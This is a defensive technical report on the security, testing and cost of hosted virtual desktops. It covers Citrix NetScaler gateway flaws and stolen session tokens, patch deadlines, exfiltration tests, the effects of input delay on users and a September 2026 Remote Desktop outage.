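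Most British environments still rely on people to check outputs. The Office for National Statistics runs one of the largest, with more than 800 projects, and its staff have had to check every output by hand, according to DARE UK's *SOAR making research output checking faster and safer*. A project that began in March 2025 has explored partly automating those checks. In *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, Smith, Albashir and colleagues describe manual checking as a major bottleneck in research on confidential data.

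Organizations can start by training researchers to submit files that pass review the first time, which is simpler than adding new software. If reviewers return a quarter of the 400 requests and researchers resubmit each one once, the extra reviews take 25 hours a week.

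## Protecting the gateways and servers that run the sessions

An output review covers only the files that people submit, so an intruder who controls the gateway or the session hosts can skip it. Because several parts of a virtual desktop system serve many people at once, the intruder may also reach far more data than any single user could.

| Part | What an intruder who controls it could do |
|---|---|
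| Gateway | Steal passwords, take over sessions and attack the servers behind it |
| Broker | Assign themselves a desktop meant for someone else |
| Administrator account | Turn redirection back on, watch live sessions or install software on every host |
| Master image, from which the system copies desktops | Put a malicious program on every new desktop |
| Shared session host | Read the files of everyone logged in to it |

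The gateway is the easiest of these machines to attack because it has to accept connections from the internet. Mandiant analysts quoted in *US, Australia warn of latest Citrix vulnerability after NetScaler advisory* (Greig, 2026) add that ordinary security software can't monitor gateways and that they often hold passwords for systems deeper in the network.

### How a stolen session token gets past the login

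After a user logs in with a password and a second factor, the gateway gives her client program a session token, a long random string. The client sends the token with each later request so that she doesn't have to keep logging in. The gateway checks the password and second factor only at login, so an intruder with a copy of the token can use her session without either one until it ends.

In 2023 attackers stole session tokens through CitrixBleed, a flaw in Citrix's NetScaler gateway. The flaw exposed parts of the gateway's memory, which could include valid tokens. Citrix disclosed it and named the fixed versions on October 10, but attacks had begun as early as August, according to *#StopRansomware*, a joint advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners. Criminals working with the LockBit ransomware group used CitrixBleed to get into Boeing's parts and distribution business.

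Citrix disclosed and patched a similar flaw, CitrixBleed 2, on June 17, 2025. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerabilities impacting Citrix NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway* (2025) later noted reports of active attacks. By July 17, it advised administrators to review their logs back to the beginning of June, so some attacks may have happened before the patch.

### Flaws that attackers exploited in 2026

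Attackers exploited at least seven more NetScaler flaws in 2026. The CVE numbers come from a public catalog of software flaws.

- CVE-2026-3055 leaked memory, much as CitrixBleed had. Citrix published its advisory on March 23, and reports date the first attacks to March 27, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability impacting Citrix NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway* (2026).
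- Citrix patched CVE-2026-8451 on June 30. Two days later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Citrix security advisory (AV26-645)* (2026) noted reports of attacks.
- Citrix patched CVE-2026-8452 the same day and described it as a flaw that could crash the gateway. On August 14 the security firm watchTowr published code that used it to take full control, and attacks followed within days, according to The Circuit (2026). CISA listed it as exploited on August 26.
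- CVE-2026-19490 let attackers skip the login on some gateways. Citrix disclosed it on August 19, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerabilities impacting Citrix NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway* (2026). Attacks date from at least September 3, as Arghire (2026) reports in *Critical NetScaler Vulnerability Exploited in Attacks*.
- CVE-2026-88771 and CVE-2026-88772 could let attackers run their own commands on the gateway. Citrix patched both on September 27, when attacks were already under way, according to Greig's *US, UK warn of exploited Citrix NetScaler zero-day bugs* (2026).
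- CVE-2026-88779 let attackers crash even fully patched gateways. Customers reported problems on October 2, and Citrix issued an advisory the next day.

Jones's *Mass exploitation of Citrix NetScaler* (2026) reports that the September attacks affected dozens of companies and government agencies in Europe and North America, and that researchers suspect a state was involved. The intruders planted web shells, small programs that let them come back. The Dutch cybersecurity agency warned that CVE-2026-88771 gave attackers full control of the gateway and direct access to the network behind it, as Zorz (2026) reports in *Citrix NetScaler RCE zero-days exploited globally for weeks*.

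The day before the patch came out, several security companies told customers to take their gateways offline, without giving evidence of a flaw. They were right, but following their advice meant cutting off everyone who worked remotely.

By late August 2026 CISA had listed 23 Citrix flaws as exploited since November 2021, and ransomware groups had used seven of them. NetScaler's popularity probably explains part of this. One scan found more than 22,000 of the appliances reachable online, which gives attackers good reason to study them. A less common gateway with fewer known flaws therefore isn't necessarily safer.

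### Patch deadlines

US federal agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. A June directive from CISA (2026) sets deadlines using four criteria: whether the system faces the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. If a flaw meets all four, agencies must also check whether anyone has already broken in, according to CyberScoop.

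Private organizations don't have to follow the directive, but three days is a sensible limit for a gateway. It is also less burdensome than it sounds, because only 1% of flaws at one large agency that CISA analyzed needed such a quick fix, according to Paubox, an email security company. Paubox also reports that organizations took a median of 43 days to fully fix a known exploited flaw in 2025. The table compares the two timelines for the NetScaler flaws.

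| Flaw | First known attacks | Patched after 3 days | Patched after 43 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| CitrixBleed | At least 40 days before the patch | Too late | Too late |
| CitrixBleed 2 | Unclear, perhaps before the patch | Perhaps too late | Too late |
| CVE-2026-3055 | 4 days after | In time | Too late |
| CVE-2026-8451 | Within 2 days | Too late | Too late |
| CVE-2026-8452 | More than 6 weeks after | In time | Barely in time |
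| CVE-2026-19490 | 15 days after | In time | Too late |
| CVE-2026-88771 and CVE-2026-88772 | Before the patch | Too late | Too late |
| CVE-2026-88779 | A day before the advisory | Too late | Too late |

Patching within three days would have come before the first known attacks on three of the nine flaws, while patching at the 43-day median would have done so for only one. Fast patching is clearly worthwhile, but attackers were exploiting at least four of these flaws before Citrix fixed them. CISA warns that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. Organizations therefore need defenses that still work after an attacker breaks into the gateway.

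CVE-2026-8452 also shows that postponing a patch is risky even when the flaw seems only to crash the gateway. Citrix patched ten critical flaws in November 2026 that could cause crashes or unexpected behavior, according to Arghire's *Citrix Patches 10 Critical NetScaler Vulnerabilities* (2026). Administrators should probably treat those as urgent too.

### Ending sessions and looking for intruders

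Installing a patch doesn't cancel stolen tokens or remove an intruder's programs. After a serious gateway flaw, administrators should work in this order:

1. **Check for a break-in.** Jones's *Citrix NetScaler exploitation began days before public notification* (2026) advises doing this before patching, since the update may not clean an infected gateway. If there are signs of an intruder, disconnect the gateway from every network but leave it switched on to preserve evidence, then rebuild it.
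2. **Install the patch** and confirm that the new version is running.
3. **End every session.** After CitrixBleed, HC3 (2023), the US health department's cybersecurity center, listed five separate commands for this, covering different kinds of connection. An administrator who runs only one may leave stolen tokens working.
4. **Replace passwords and keys.** This includes those of everyone who logged in while the gateway was vulnerable, and any that the gateway itself stored.
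5. **Search the logs and the servers behind the gateway.** One session in use from two internet addresses may mean that someone has stolen its token, although a user who switches from home Wi-Fi to a phone connection looks much the same.

If the attacks have already started, the first step shouldn't delay the second for long. An organization that can't check quickly should disconnect the gateway until it can.

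Users will mind being disconnected at the gateway less than administrators fear, because their programs usually keep running on the session host and they can log in again and carry on. Setting sessions to expire after a working day also limits how long a stolen token works.

### Separate administrator accounts

An administrator should have one account for email and ordinary work and another, with its own password and hardware token, for managing the virtual desktops. She should use the second account only from a company device kept for that purpose. Otherwise, a malicious attachment in her email could give an intruder control of the whole system.

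Several limited administrator accounts are safer than one that can do everything. The person who maintains the gateway does not need to edit the master image, and changes to the image should have a second person's approval because they affect every desktop. Administrator rights can expire after a few hours. Helpdesk staff often need to view a user's screen, but the system can require the user's consent each time.

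A gateway's management pages should be reachable only from an internal network. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, attackers could exploit one of the flaws that Citrix disclosed in June 2025 only if they could reach the gateway's management addresses.

A small company with only two administrators can't separate every role, but it can still send its logs to an outside service where neither administrator can edit them.

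### Shared hosts, single-user hosts and rebuilding

Many organizations put several users on one session host because sharing an operating system saves memory and licenses. Each user has a separate login, but an intruder with administrator control of the host can bypass that separation.

Suppose 1,000 people share 50 hosts, 20 on each. An intruder who controls one host for a day can reach 20 people's sessions. If the broker assigns people to hosts at random each morning, an intruder who stays for five working days can reach the sessions of about 96 different people. On a host dedicated to one person, the intruder can reach only that person's sessions.

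Single-user hosts are worth paying for when a few people, such as lawyers on a merger or engineers with access to unreleased designs, handle much more valuable data than everyone else. Administrators need them too, since their passwords give access to so much. For other staff, it may be enough to keep departments on separate hosts, so that an infected marketing desktop doesn't share a machine with payroll.

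Rebuilding a desktop from the master image at logout removes malware that an intruder installed. Administrators can't rebuild a shared host until everyone has logged out, which is why many organizations would probably do it overnight. A desktop can keep running for weeks if its user closes the window without logging out, so administrators should set a time limit for disconnected sessions.

Rebuilding a host has no effect on passwords that an intruder has stolen. Malware can also return from the user's saved settings and files, which the system loads at the next login, or from the master image. Rebuilding also destroys evidence, so each host needs to send its logs to another server as it runs.

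### Protecting session recordings

Some organizations record the screens of administrators or people who handle sensitive data. After a break-in, these recordings can show which customers' records an intruder opened, unlike ordinary login logs. But the archive holds a copy of everything that appeared on those screens, including records that the system's administrators may not be allowed to open.

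If session recordings take about as much space as the screen images sent over the network, 1,000 office workers would produce 300 to 500 gigabytes in a seven-hour day, or 20 to 30 terabytes in three months. Recording only the most sensitive programs takes less storage and intrudes less on staff.

The recordings should be encrypted and sent to a separate server, whose administrators don't also manage the virtual desktops. Session hosts should be able to add recordings but not read or delete them, so that an intruder on a host can't erase the evidence. Playback should require a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the server should log each viewing.

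It is hard to decide how long to keep session records, because a leak like TSMC's can go unnoticed for a long time. A reasonable compromise is to keep video for a few months and the much smaller logs of who opened what for several years.

### A thousand laptops or one system

Whether moving data from laptops to a virtual desktop system reduces the total risk depends on how the company spreads its data and how well it defends the central system. Consider a hypothetical company with 1,000 laptops, each holding 0.5% of its customer records, with some overlap. If thieves or malware get the data from 2% of the laptops each year, those twenty leaks expose up to 10% of the records. A hosted system that leaks every record in a break-in would also expose an average of 10% a year if it suffered one break-in every ten years.

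Even if the average loss were the same, the company might prefer to keep the data on laptops. It could probably survive twenty small leaks, but one leak of every record could ruin it.

The result is very different when many people hold the same files. If eighty programmers each have all the source code on a laptop, and each laptop has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance that at least one leaks it that year is about 80%. A hosted copy with a 10% chance of leaking in a year is much safer, provided the programmers no longer keep copies on their laptops.

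This comparison still understates the risk of laptops. A company that uses them usually has central file servers, a VPN gateway and a tool that can install software on every laptop, and an intruder could use any of these to reach a lot of data. NetScaler is also a VPN gateway, so the 2026 flaws threatened companies without virtual desktops too. For a company that uses laptops, switching to hosted desktops adds some central risk but removes much of the risk from the laptops.

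| Hosting is probably safer when | Laptops are probably safer when |
|---|---|
| Many people need the same valuable files | Each person needs a small, different part of the data |
| Someone can patch the gateway within three days, even at weekends | Patches wait for monthly maintenance |
| An intruder at the gateway still needs another login to reach the files | The gateway leads straight to the file servers |
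| Session hosts can't send files to the internet | Session hosts have open internet access |
| People would otherwise use personal or badly managed laptops | The company manages and encrypts its laptops well |

Most organizations with valuable shared files should host them, but they don't have to put everything in one system. Boeing's distribution business kept its computers separate from the rest of the company, which may have limited how far the LockBit attackers could go. Separate systems help most when they have different administrator accounts and no shared passwords. They help less against a gateway flaw if they all use the same gateway software.

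A small company with nobody to install patches on a Sunday can rent a gateway that the vendor runs. Citrix had already updated its own cloud service when the Canadian Centre warned other customers about the March 2026 flaw. However, a company that rents its gateway depends on the vendor's security, and a flaw that attackers find first could expose many customers at once.

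## Testing whether data can still leave

The settings that keep data inside a hosted desktop are spread across several places, including the session hosts, client programs, sign-in rules and firewall, and one forgotten exception can let data out despite the other settings. The surest way to find an open path is to try to take something out, which testers do with harmless files in an acceptance test before any real data goes in. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Security Standard* (2026), which also covers the department's suppliers, requires tests before launch to check that the filters work and raise alerts.

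### How to run the test

1. **Write down the expected results first.** Otherwise it is tempting to explain away a surprise.
2. **Make the marked files.** Fill them with invented records in the same format as the real ones, so that software that looks for customer numbers has something to find. Put a different code in each file. If one turns up somewhere unexpected, the code shows which test it came from.
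3. **Plant the files.** Put some on the session host to send out and others on the user's device to bring in.
4. **Log in as an ordinary user.** An administrator's account may have different permissions.
5. **Try every path, in both directions, from every type of client.** Include the paths that should work, because people who can't use the approved route will look for another one.
6. **Check the destination.** An error message doesn't prove that nothing arrived. Look for the file at the other end, compare it with the original, and note the time and the name of the session host.
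7. **Check the alerts.** The head of security should know about the test, but the people who answer alerts shouldn't, so that they respond as they normally would.
8. **Fix the faults and repeat the tests they affected.** Then delete the files.

The Department for Work and Pensions has its teams first run new controls in a "log-only" mode to see how much ordinary work the controls would interrupt. A test at that stage will show files reaching their destination and alerts going off, so testers have to repeat it once the controls start blocking transfers.

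### An example with 48 tests

Suppose a company is testing Azure Virtual Desktop for its software engineers, who are allowed to paste plain text into the session but not to copy anything out. The testers use the full client on a Windows laptop, the full client on a Mac, and a browser on a home PC. Testing each of the eight paths in both directions on all three clients takes 48 tests.

The company doesn't allow browser logins. Testers confirm that this rule works, then lift it for their own account, because otherwise it would determine the result of all sixteen browser tests. In a report on protecting AI model weights, the US research organization RAND (2024) similarly recommends that testers check each independent layer of security separately and count the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. OpenAI has applied the same idea to its research network, where, according to SecurityWeek,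 it redrew the internal boundaries so that an intruder who controls one program can't reach the internet through that program alone.

These results are illustrative, with the failures in bold.

| Path and direction | Expected | Windows client | Mac client | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipboard, out | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Clipboard, plain text in | Arrives | Arrived | Arrived | Arrived |
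| Local drive, out | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Local drive, in | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Phone plugged into the computer, out | Blocked | **Arrived** | Blocked | Blocked |
| Phone plugged into the computer, in | Blocked | **Arrived** | Blocked | Blocked |
| Low-level USB, out | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Low-level USB, in | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
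| Redirected printer, out | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Scanner, in | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Screenshot, out | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Typing, in | Arrives | Arrived | Arrived | Arrived |
| Upload to a website, out | Blocked, with alert | Blocked, with alert | Blocked, with alert | **Arrived, no alert** |
| Download from a website, in | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
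| Release folder, out | Arrives after review | Arrived after review | Arrived after review | Arrived after review |
| Import folder, in | Arrives after checks | Arrived after checks | Arrived after checks | Arrived after checks |

Two faults caused the three failures. First, the administrators turned off local drives and low-level USB but overlooked the separate setting for phones and cameras, which is on by default. They should turn that setting off and repeat all six phone tests.

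The upload test failed because of an old firewall rule, not because the user connected through a browser. An upload goes straight from the session host to the website, whichever client the user has. The testers' notes show that the browser session ran on a different host from the other two. Months earlier, an administrator had let that host reach a file-sharing website to install a program, and nobody removed the rule. There was no alert because the firewall allowed the destination and the file was too small to trigger a volume alert. After removing the rule, the testers should send a large file to a test server that the company owns, to check that the volume alert works.

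The testers were lucky to find this fault. If one host in fifty has a bad firewall rule, testers whose sessions are randomly assigned to three different hosts have only a 6% chance of reaching the faulty one. The company should therefore compare the firewall rules on all its hosts and run an automatic upload test on each one.

The 48 tests take one person about eight hours, at ten minutes each. A company with sensitive recordings should add sound as a ninth path, which makes 54 tests. A second group of users with different settings needs its own set of tests.

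### What a passed test cannot show

A phone can photograph the screen, so there is no point in testing that. Testers can instead check whether investigators can trace a photograph from its watermark, or whether a guard stops someone who carries a phone into a restricted room.

Information that people remember is even harder to control. RAND points out that an AI model's architecture, or basic design, is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take away. None of the tests in the table can detect that.

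A checklist also covers only the routes and tools that the testers thought of. The Mac passed the screenshot test with the program they tried, but Microsoft warns that other programs may still capture the screen. RAND assumes that some attack methods are unknown to security experts, especially methods that governments use. Software flaws can also make a good result misleading. In September 2026, a company could have passed all 48 tests while using a NetScaler gateway that attackers already knew how to take over.

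Outside testers can find some of what a checklist misses. RAND recommends giving a skilled team an employee's login, the system's design and code, and enough money to attempt complicated attacks. This costs far more than a day of checklist tests, so it makes most sense for an organization's most valuable data.

A cap on outgoing data offers some protection against unknown methods of stealing it, as long as the data has to pass through the cap. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable governments, proposes enforcing such a cap in hardware so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. Testers can check a cap by trying to send data faster than it allows, without knowing how an attacker would get around the other controls.

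### SC-7(10) and how often to repeat the test

Many security rules draw on SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of controls for protecting computer systems. Control SC-7 covers the boundary between a system and outside networks. Its enhancement SC-7(10) requires an organization to prevent exfiltration and to test for it at a frequency the organization chooses. NIST says the prevention requirement covers accidental leaks as well as theft. Its suggested techniques include disconnecting outside networks when no one needs them and comparing the volume and type of traffic with what is normal.

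ATO Pathways' *SC-7.10* lists SC-7(10) in the strictest baseline of FedRAMP, the US program for approving cloud services for government use. Thiergart and colleagues also include it in their draft, but don't say how often to test. The UK Ministry of Defence's *DEF STAN 05-138 Issue 4* requires suppliers at the upper two of its four levels to test at least every 12 months, and to try covert channels (routes that nobody intended to carry data) as well as authorized ones.

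Testing once a year is not enough for a system that changes often. If a path opens on a random day, an annual test will find it after six months on average, and a monthly test after about two weeks. A reasonable schedule is to run the full set every quarter, which takes about four working days a year in the example, and to repeat the relevant tests after any change to the clients, the master image or the firewall.

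Software can test the network connection much more often. RAND describes "blue-dye testing", in which a program inside the protected network keeps trying to contact a server on the internet. If the server receives a message, the network isn't isolated. A company could run a simple version on every session host each hour. This wouldn't test the clipboard, phones or printers, so people would still need to do the quarterly tests.

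### The estimate of 300 unintended communications a year

Many US networks that hold secret and top secret information run automated tests of this kind, even though they are supposed to have no connection to the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communications on such networks occurred about 300 times a year.

This figure deserves only limited trust. RAND doesn't name the expert or cite any records. It is also unclear whether the figure is for each network, which would mean isolation fails almost every day, or a total, which for a hundred networks would mean each one fails about three times a year. The report doesn't define a communication event either. It might be a single test message or a cable left in the wrong socket for a week, and neither would necessarily mean that any secrets got out.

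The expert may well have had direct knowledge, since the 32 people RAND interviewed included six government information security specialists. The claim is also plausible because people reconnect isolated systems for ordinary reasons. For example, engineers fixing an urgent fault may plug in a testing device that has its own network connection. RAND warns that a skilled attacker could cause such a fault on purpose and wait for someone to make this mistake.

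The estimate is good enough to show that isolation can fail repeatedly even on networks whose owners take it very seriously, but not to use in a risk calculation. A company can estimate how often isolation fails on its own session hosts by running the hourly test for a few months.

### What to measure between tests

NIST tells organizations to record the reason for each exception to their network rules and how long it should last, and to remove exceptions that are no longer needed. The number of exceptions still open matters more than the number granted. A company that grants ten a month and closes four will have 72 more open after a year. Any exception past its end date needs attention, as the failed upload in the example shows.

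**Data sent out per session.** This count should cover everything the session host sends except screen images, which need their own count. Weekly and monthly totals for each user also matter, because someone who sends out 40 megabytes a day would never trigger a 500-megabyte daily alert but could take the 2-gigabyte customer database from the earlier example in 50 working days. Normal activity varies by job, so the Department for Work and Pensions requires a baseline that allows for different kinds of work. It also calls for stricter controls on people who are about to leave their jobs.

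Tests of alert response should measure the time from the alert until someone stops the transfer or confirms that it is harmless, and some should take place at night. OpenAI halts a process if its staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Stopping by default is a good rule because a slow response then interrupts work instead of letting a theft continue. The automatic limit on outgoing data is still necessary because an intruder can copy a lot in 30 minutes.

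If the company admits only its own devices, no login from any other device should succeed. Administrators can check this by comparing the login records with the list of company devices. If the company allows some personal devices, it should count their logins separately and check what those users can reach.

**Signs that staff are working around the system.** Blocked connections are a useful clue. The UK Ministry of Defence requires many of its suppliers to identify the users behind them. If twelve engineers try to reach the same blocked website in one week, they probably need something from it, and an approved copy inside the hosted environment may solve the problem. Other signs include:

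- staff emailing work to their personal addresses
- photographs of screens in helpdesk requests
- a drop in release requests after the review queue gets longer
- a team that hardly uses its hosted desktops but still finishes its work

Each of these can have an innocent explanation, so managers should ask the staff involved what is slowing them down. People will answer honestly only if they don't expect to be punished.

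## What remote desktops cost in money and working time

People mostly bypass a hosted desktop when it slows them down, so its budget should include lost working time. In an ordinary office, that time can easily cost more than the servers, although it doesn't appear on any invoice.

### Where a hosted desktop saves time

With a hosted desktop, people can return to the same unfinished work at home, in another office or on a borrowed company laptop. The market research firm IDC (2026) says desktop as a service, in which a provider runs the hosted desktops, can quickly create and retire hundreds of thousands of them in response to signals as simple as a login. IDC cautions that customers give up some control in return for less operational work.

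Losing a laptop is also less disruptive with a remote desktop, because the session keeps running on the server and the user can continue from a spare device within an hour or so. Rebuilding an engineer's ordinary laptop, with all its tools and settings, might take a day or two.

Hosted desktops save only a little working time when staff join or replace a device. Suppose a company with 200 staff saves two days of setup for each of the 40 people it hires in a year, and a day and a half for each of ten staff who lose or break a device. That comes to 760 hours a year, which the company would lose again if the hosted desktop slowed everyone down by just over a minute a day.

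People who work with very large files gain much more, because they can use powerful machines next to the data. Downloading a two-terabyte file over a home connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 44 hours. A server on a 10-gigabit network in the same data center can read it in about 27 minutes.

Britain's secure research environments have invested heavily in such machines. More than half now offer high-performance computing, and the share offering graphics processors (GPUs) or other AI computing rose from under half in 2023 to 70%, according to DARE UK's *Understanding the TRE landscape*. Researchers may still have to compete for these machines. *Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024* (Welpton, 2025) found researchers increasingly frustrated by the amount of computing power available. The UK Data Service's *SecureLab User Experience Survey* found that users of that service also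 wanted faster processing.

LinkedIn and Uber have moved many engineers to hosted development environments and reported faster setup and builds (turning source code into a working program). Their engineers mostly connect through a remote code editor or a terminal, which send text rather than images. The gains come largely from bigger servers and ready-to-use copies of the code. A display-only desktop could offer the same gains, but its users would have to wait for each letter they type to travel to the server and back before it appears. These companies' results therefore don't show how productive engineers would be with a display-only desktop.

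### How delay affects typing and pointing

Distance sets a minimum delay for each round trip between the user's device and the session host. A signal in optical fiber takes about one millisecond to cover 100 kilometers and return, so a server 5,000 kilometers away adds at least 50 milliseconds before any processing.

Schmid, Bierschneider and colleagues (2023) measured how delay affects typing in *Effects of Text Input Latency on Performance and Task Load*. They tested 31 people, mostly computer science students. Each person typed with a delay of 20 milliseconds and again with 200 milliseconds. One task was to copy a short text, and the other was to find and delete 15 highlighted wrong characters using the keyboard.

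With the delay, people took 4% longer per character to copy text, a difference that could be due to chance. They did not make more mistakes, but they found the work more frustrating. Correcting the text took about 20% longer, because people had to see where the cursor was before deciding what to do next, and holding down an arrow key could move it past the right place.

Programming and editing are probably closer to the correction task, since both involve a lot of moving around in existing text. The experiment didn't test free writing, and each task was short. Some participants said they adapted to the delay fairly quickly.

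A second experiment measured pointing with a mouse. In *Effects of Small Latency Variations in 2D Target Selection Tasks*, Schmid, Röhr and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people to click still and moving circles on a screen as quickly as possible, with an added delay of either 50 or 150 milliseconds.

| Task | Shorter delay | Longer delay |
|---|---|---|
| Copying text, time per character | 0.291 seconds | 0.303 seconds |
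| Copying text, incorrect key presses | 11% | 11% |
| Deleting 15 wrong characters | 38.9 seconds | 46.5 seconds |
| Clicking a still target | 0.66 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| Clicking a still target, errors | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| Clicking a moving target | 0.69 seconds | 0.98 seconds |
| Clicking a moving target, errors | 13% | 23% |

An extra 100 milliseconds of delay added 270 milliseconds to each click on a still target, probably because people steer the pointer in several small movements and wait for the screen after each one. At that rate, someone who clicks 2,000 times a day would lose nine minutes. This is only a rough estimate for office work, where people often stop to read or think between clicks.

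The experimenters also varied the delay by up to 50 milliseconds in either direction. This raised the time for still targets from 0.77 to 0.81 seconds and had no clear effect on moving ones. For ordinary pointing, a long delay therefore matters much more than a slightly uneven one. But the delay on internet connections sometimes varies far more than this, and larger variations can be worse than a constant delay.

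In the earlier studies that Schmid and colleagues review, the shortest delay people notice depends on the task. In careful comparisons, people noticed delays of about 20 milliseconds when tapping a touchscreen and as little as 2 milliseconds when dragging an object across one. When drawing or writing on the screen, they noticed delays only from about 59 milliseconds. One pointing study measured an effect on performance at 16 milliseconds.

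A reasonable target for people who edit or program all day is less than 100 milliseconds between pressing a key and seeing the letter on screen. The typing and pointing experiments each compared only two average delays, so they can't show exactly what delay starts to cause harm. People who mostly read or fill in forms can probably tolerate longer delays.

Administrators often measure only the network's round-trip time, which leaves out processing time at each end. After six months of measurements in a company, Arellano-Usón, Magaña and colleagues concluded in *Evaluation of RTT as an estimation of interactivity time for QoE evaluation* (2023) that round-trip time is not enough to judge users' experience where the network is already fast. A buyer could instead film a keyboard and screen with a phone's slow-motion camera and count the frames between pressing a key and seeing the letter appear.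 At 240 frames a second, each frame lasts about four milliseconds. The trial should use invented data and take place at a busy time of day, from a typical employee's home.

### Calls, monitors, travel and blocked copying

Video calls often run worse on a remote desktop than ordinary work does. If the meeting program runs on the session host, the webcam picture goes from the laptop to the host and then to the meeting service. The other participants' video comes back through the host, which has to compress it again as part of the screen image.

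The quality of a remote desktop depends partly on the product. *Remote access protocols for Desktop-as-a-Service solutions*, a 2019 comparison, found that every system tested except TeamViewer gave an excellent picture in at least three quarters of frames during office work. The systems differed more with video, where fast changes on the screen added delay. Current versions may do better, but these results are a good reason to include a real video meeting in any trial.

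Multimedia redirection can improve calls, but if a colleague shares a confidential drawing, it reaches the device as video outside the protected session. It is simpler to take routine calls on a company laptop outside the session and use the hosted meeting program only for calls that involve sensitive material. People using thin clients may not be able to do this.

Extra monitors increase the load too. A 4K monitor has four times as many pixels as an ordinary high-definition one, so a desktop shown on two of them has eight times as many pixels to refresh. A second monitor showing a still document adds little traffic, but scrolling through large drawings on both can overload a desktop that seemed fast in a demonstration on one small screen.

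Employees cannot use a remote desktop offline. Someone who spends three hours a week on trains without a reliable connection could lose 132 hours of work over 44 working weeks. Most people who travel that much should have a managed laptop for non-sensitive work and connect to the remote desktop only when they need protected files.

Clipboard restrictions waste time in smaller amounts. Someone who retypes an order number or error message 15 times a day, at 20 seconds each, loses five minutes. Moving files takes longer and can be confusing. Welpton reports that researchers with access to a secure environment found the procedures for bringing files in and taking results out the most unclear and bureaucratic part of using it. Waiting for an output reviewer adds to the delay, though people can often do something else in the meantime.

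### What surveys of virtual desktops found

The most detailed recent survey is fairly positive. Of 59 IT professionals whose organizations used virtual desktops or similar services, 66% rated the experience of users as good or very good, and 8% rated it poor or very poor, according to Recast Software's *VDI Isn’t Done. It’s Being Reworked* (2026). But many reported recurring problems:

| Problem | At least sometimes | Often or very often |
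|---|---|---|
| Slow performance or delay | 64% | 25% |
| Disconnected or unstable sessions | 59% | 22% |
| Slow logins | 53% | 14% |
| Audio or video | 49% | 15% |
| Printing and other equipment | 44% | 20% |

The respondents were IT staff answering on behalf of users, who might have answered less generously themselves. The sample is also small, and Recast Software says it doesn't represent the wider market.

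A larger survey of 1,000 IT workers by Nexthink, which sells software for monitoring workplace computers, found that 31% of organizations had problems every day that needed a virtual desktop specialist, and another 40% had them every week, according to BetaNews' *Over 30 percent of organizations need daily specialist support*. Some of these problems would have happened on laptops too, since failing applications were among the most common complaints.

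Vendors' surveys can differ widely on how satisfied customers are. Channel Insider's *Parallels Survey Highlights EUC Strategy Reset* reports that 66% of organizations surveyed by Parallels, which sells remote desktop software, were looking for a new virtual desktop product in 2026. In Recast Software's survey, only 13% planned to move to a different platform, and one respondent in 63 planned to abandon an existing system entirely. The questions and samples differed, but a company that wants customers to switch also has a reason to emphasize dissatisfaction.

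None of these surveys measured how long tasks took. An organization can learn more by timing 20 of its own staff on ordinary tasks, such as opening a large spreadsheet or building a program, on both a laptop and a hosted desktop. Repeating the test after a month would give them time to get used to the system.

### The September 2026 outage

A fault in a shared remote desktop system can stop everyone who depends on it from working, whereas a faulty laptop update usually stops only the people whose laptops it affects.

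Microsoft's monthly security updates for September 2026, released on September 8, fixed a record 974 flaws but disrupted Remote Desktop Services, the part of Windows Server that many organizations use to run remote sessions on their own servers. Microsoft acknowledged the problem on September 11 and released a fix on September 14, according to *Microsoft Releases Emergency Patch to Fix RDS Vulnerability* (Muncaster, 2026).

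Connections failed after several minutes on some servers, while other servers froze as people tried to sign in. Born's Tech and Windows World (2026) reported that the fault logged users out and kept them from logging back in. OffSeq's *September Windows Server updates break Remote Desktop Services* (2026) reported that some administrators could restore service only by forcing the server to restart.

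Administrators could also remove the update, but this reopened the security flaws it had fixed. Microsoft provided a temporary workaround that some administrators could apply through central policy settings. The fault didn't affect Windows 365 or Azure Virtual Desktop, according to Microsoft's *September 8, 2026—KB5122871 (OS Build 26100.33438)* (2026). Hosted services like these can still have outages of their own.

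*Проблемы Windows и Citrix обострили вопрос миграции VDI* (2026), an article from the Russian technology publisher Открытые системы, reports that some Citrix customers also had trouble. New connections hung, users couldn't end their sessions properly, and some saw a black screen at login. The article recommends testing updates on an isolated part of the system before releasing them to everyone.

OffSeq describes servers that worked normally at first and failed only after a few hours or after users logged out. An administrator who tested the update with one successful login could have missed this fault and approved the update for the whole company.

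A better method is to update two session hosts and have a dozen volunteers work on them for a full day, then log out and log back in the next morning. If nothing breaks, the company can update the rest and still meet a three-day deadline for fixing dangerous flaws. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, a day may be too long to wait, and the company may have to accept a greater risk of an outage.

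If the outage kept 200 people from working for one eight-hour day, they would lose 1,600 working hours. A company that installed the update on Tuesday evening and waited for the fix could have lost four working days, or 6,400 hours for the same 200 people. Most companies would have removed the update or applied the workaround sooner, and staff with laptops could have done other work. Organizations that can't stop for a day need a second way to reach critical programs, preferably one that doesn't receive the same updates at the same time.

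### A yearly budget for 200 users

As an example, a company could give 200 people either hosted desktops or well-managed laptops. The prices below are round assumptions rather than quotes. Real prices vary with region, contract length and desktop size, so a buyer should replace these figures with current offers.

| Yearly cost | Hosted desktops | Managed laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting, at $70 per user per month | $168,000 | None |
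| Windows, device management and sign-in licenses, at $20 per user per month | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Devices replaced every four years, at $600 or $1,600 each | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| Graphics processors for 20 people | $70,400 | $20,000 |
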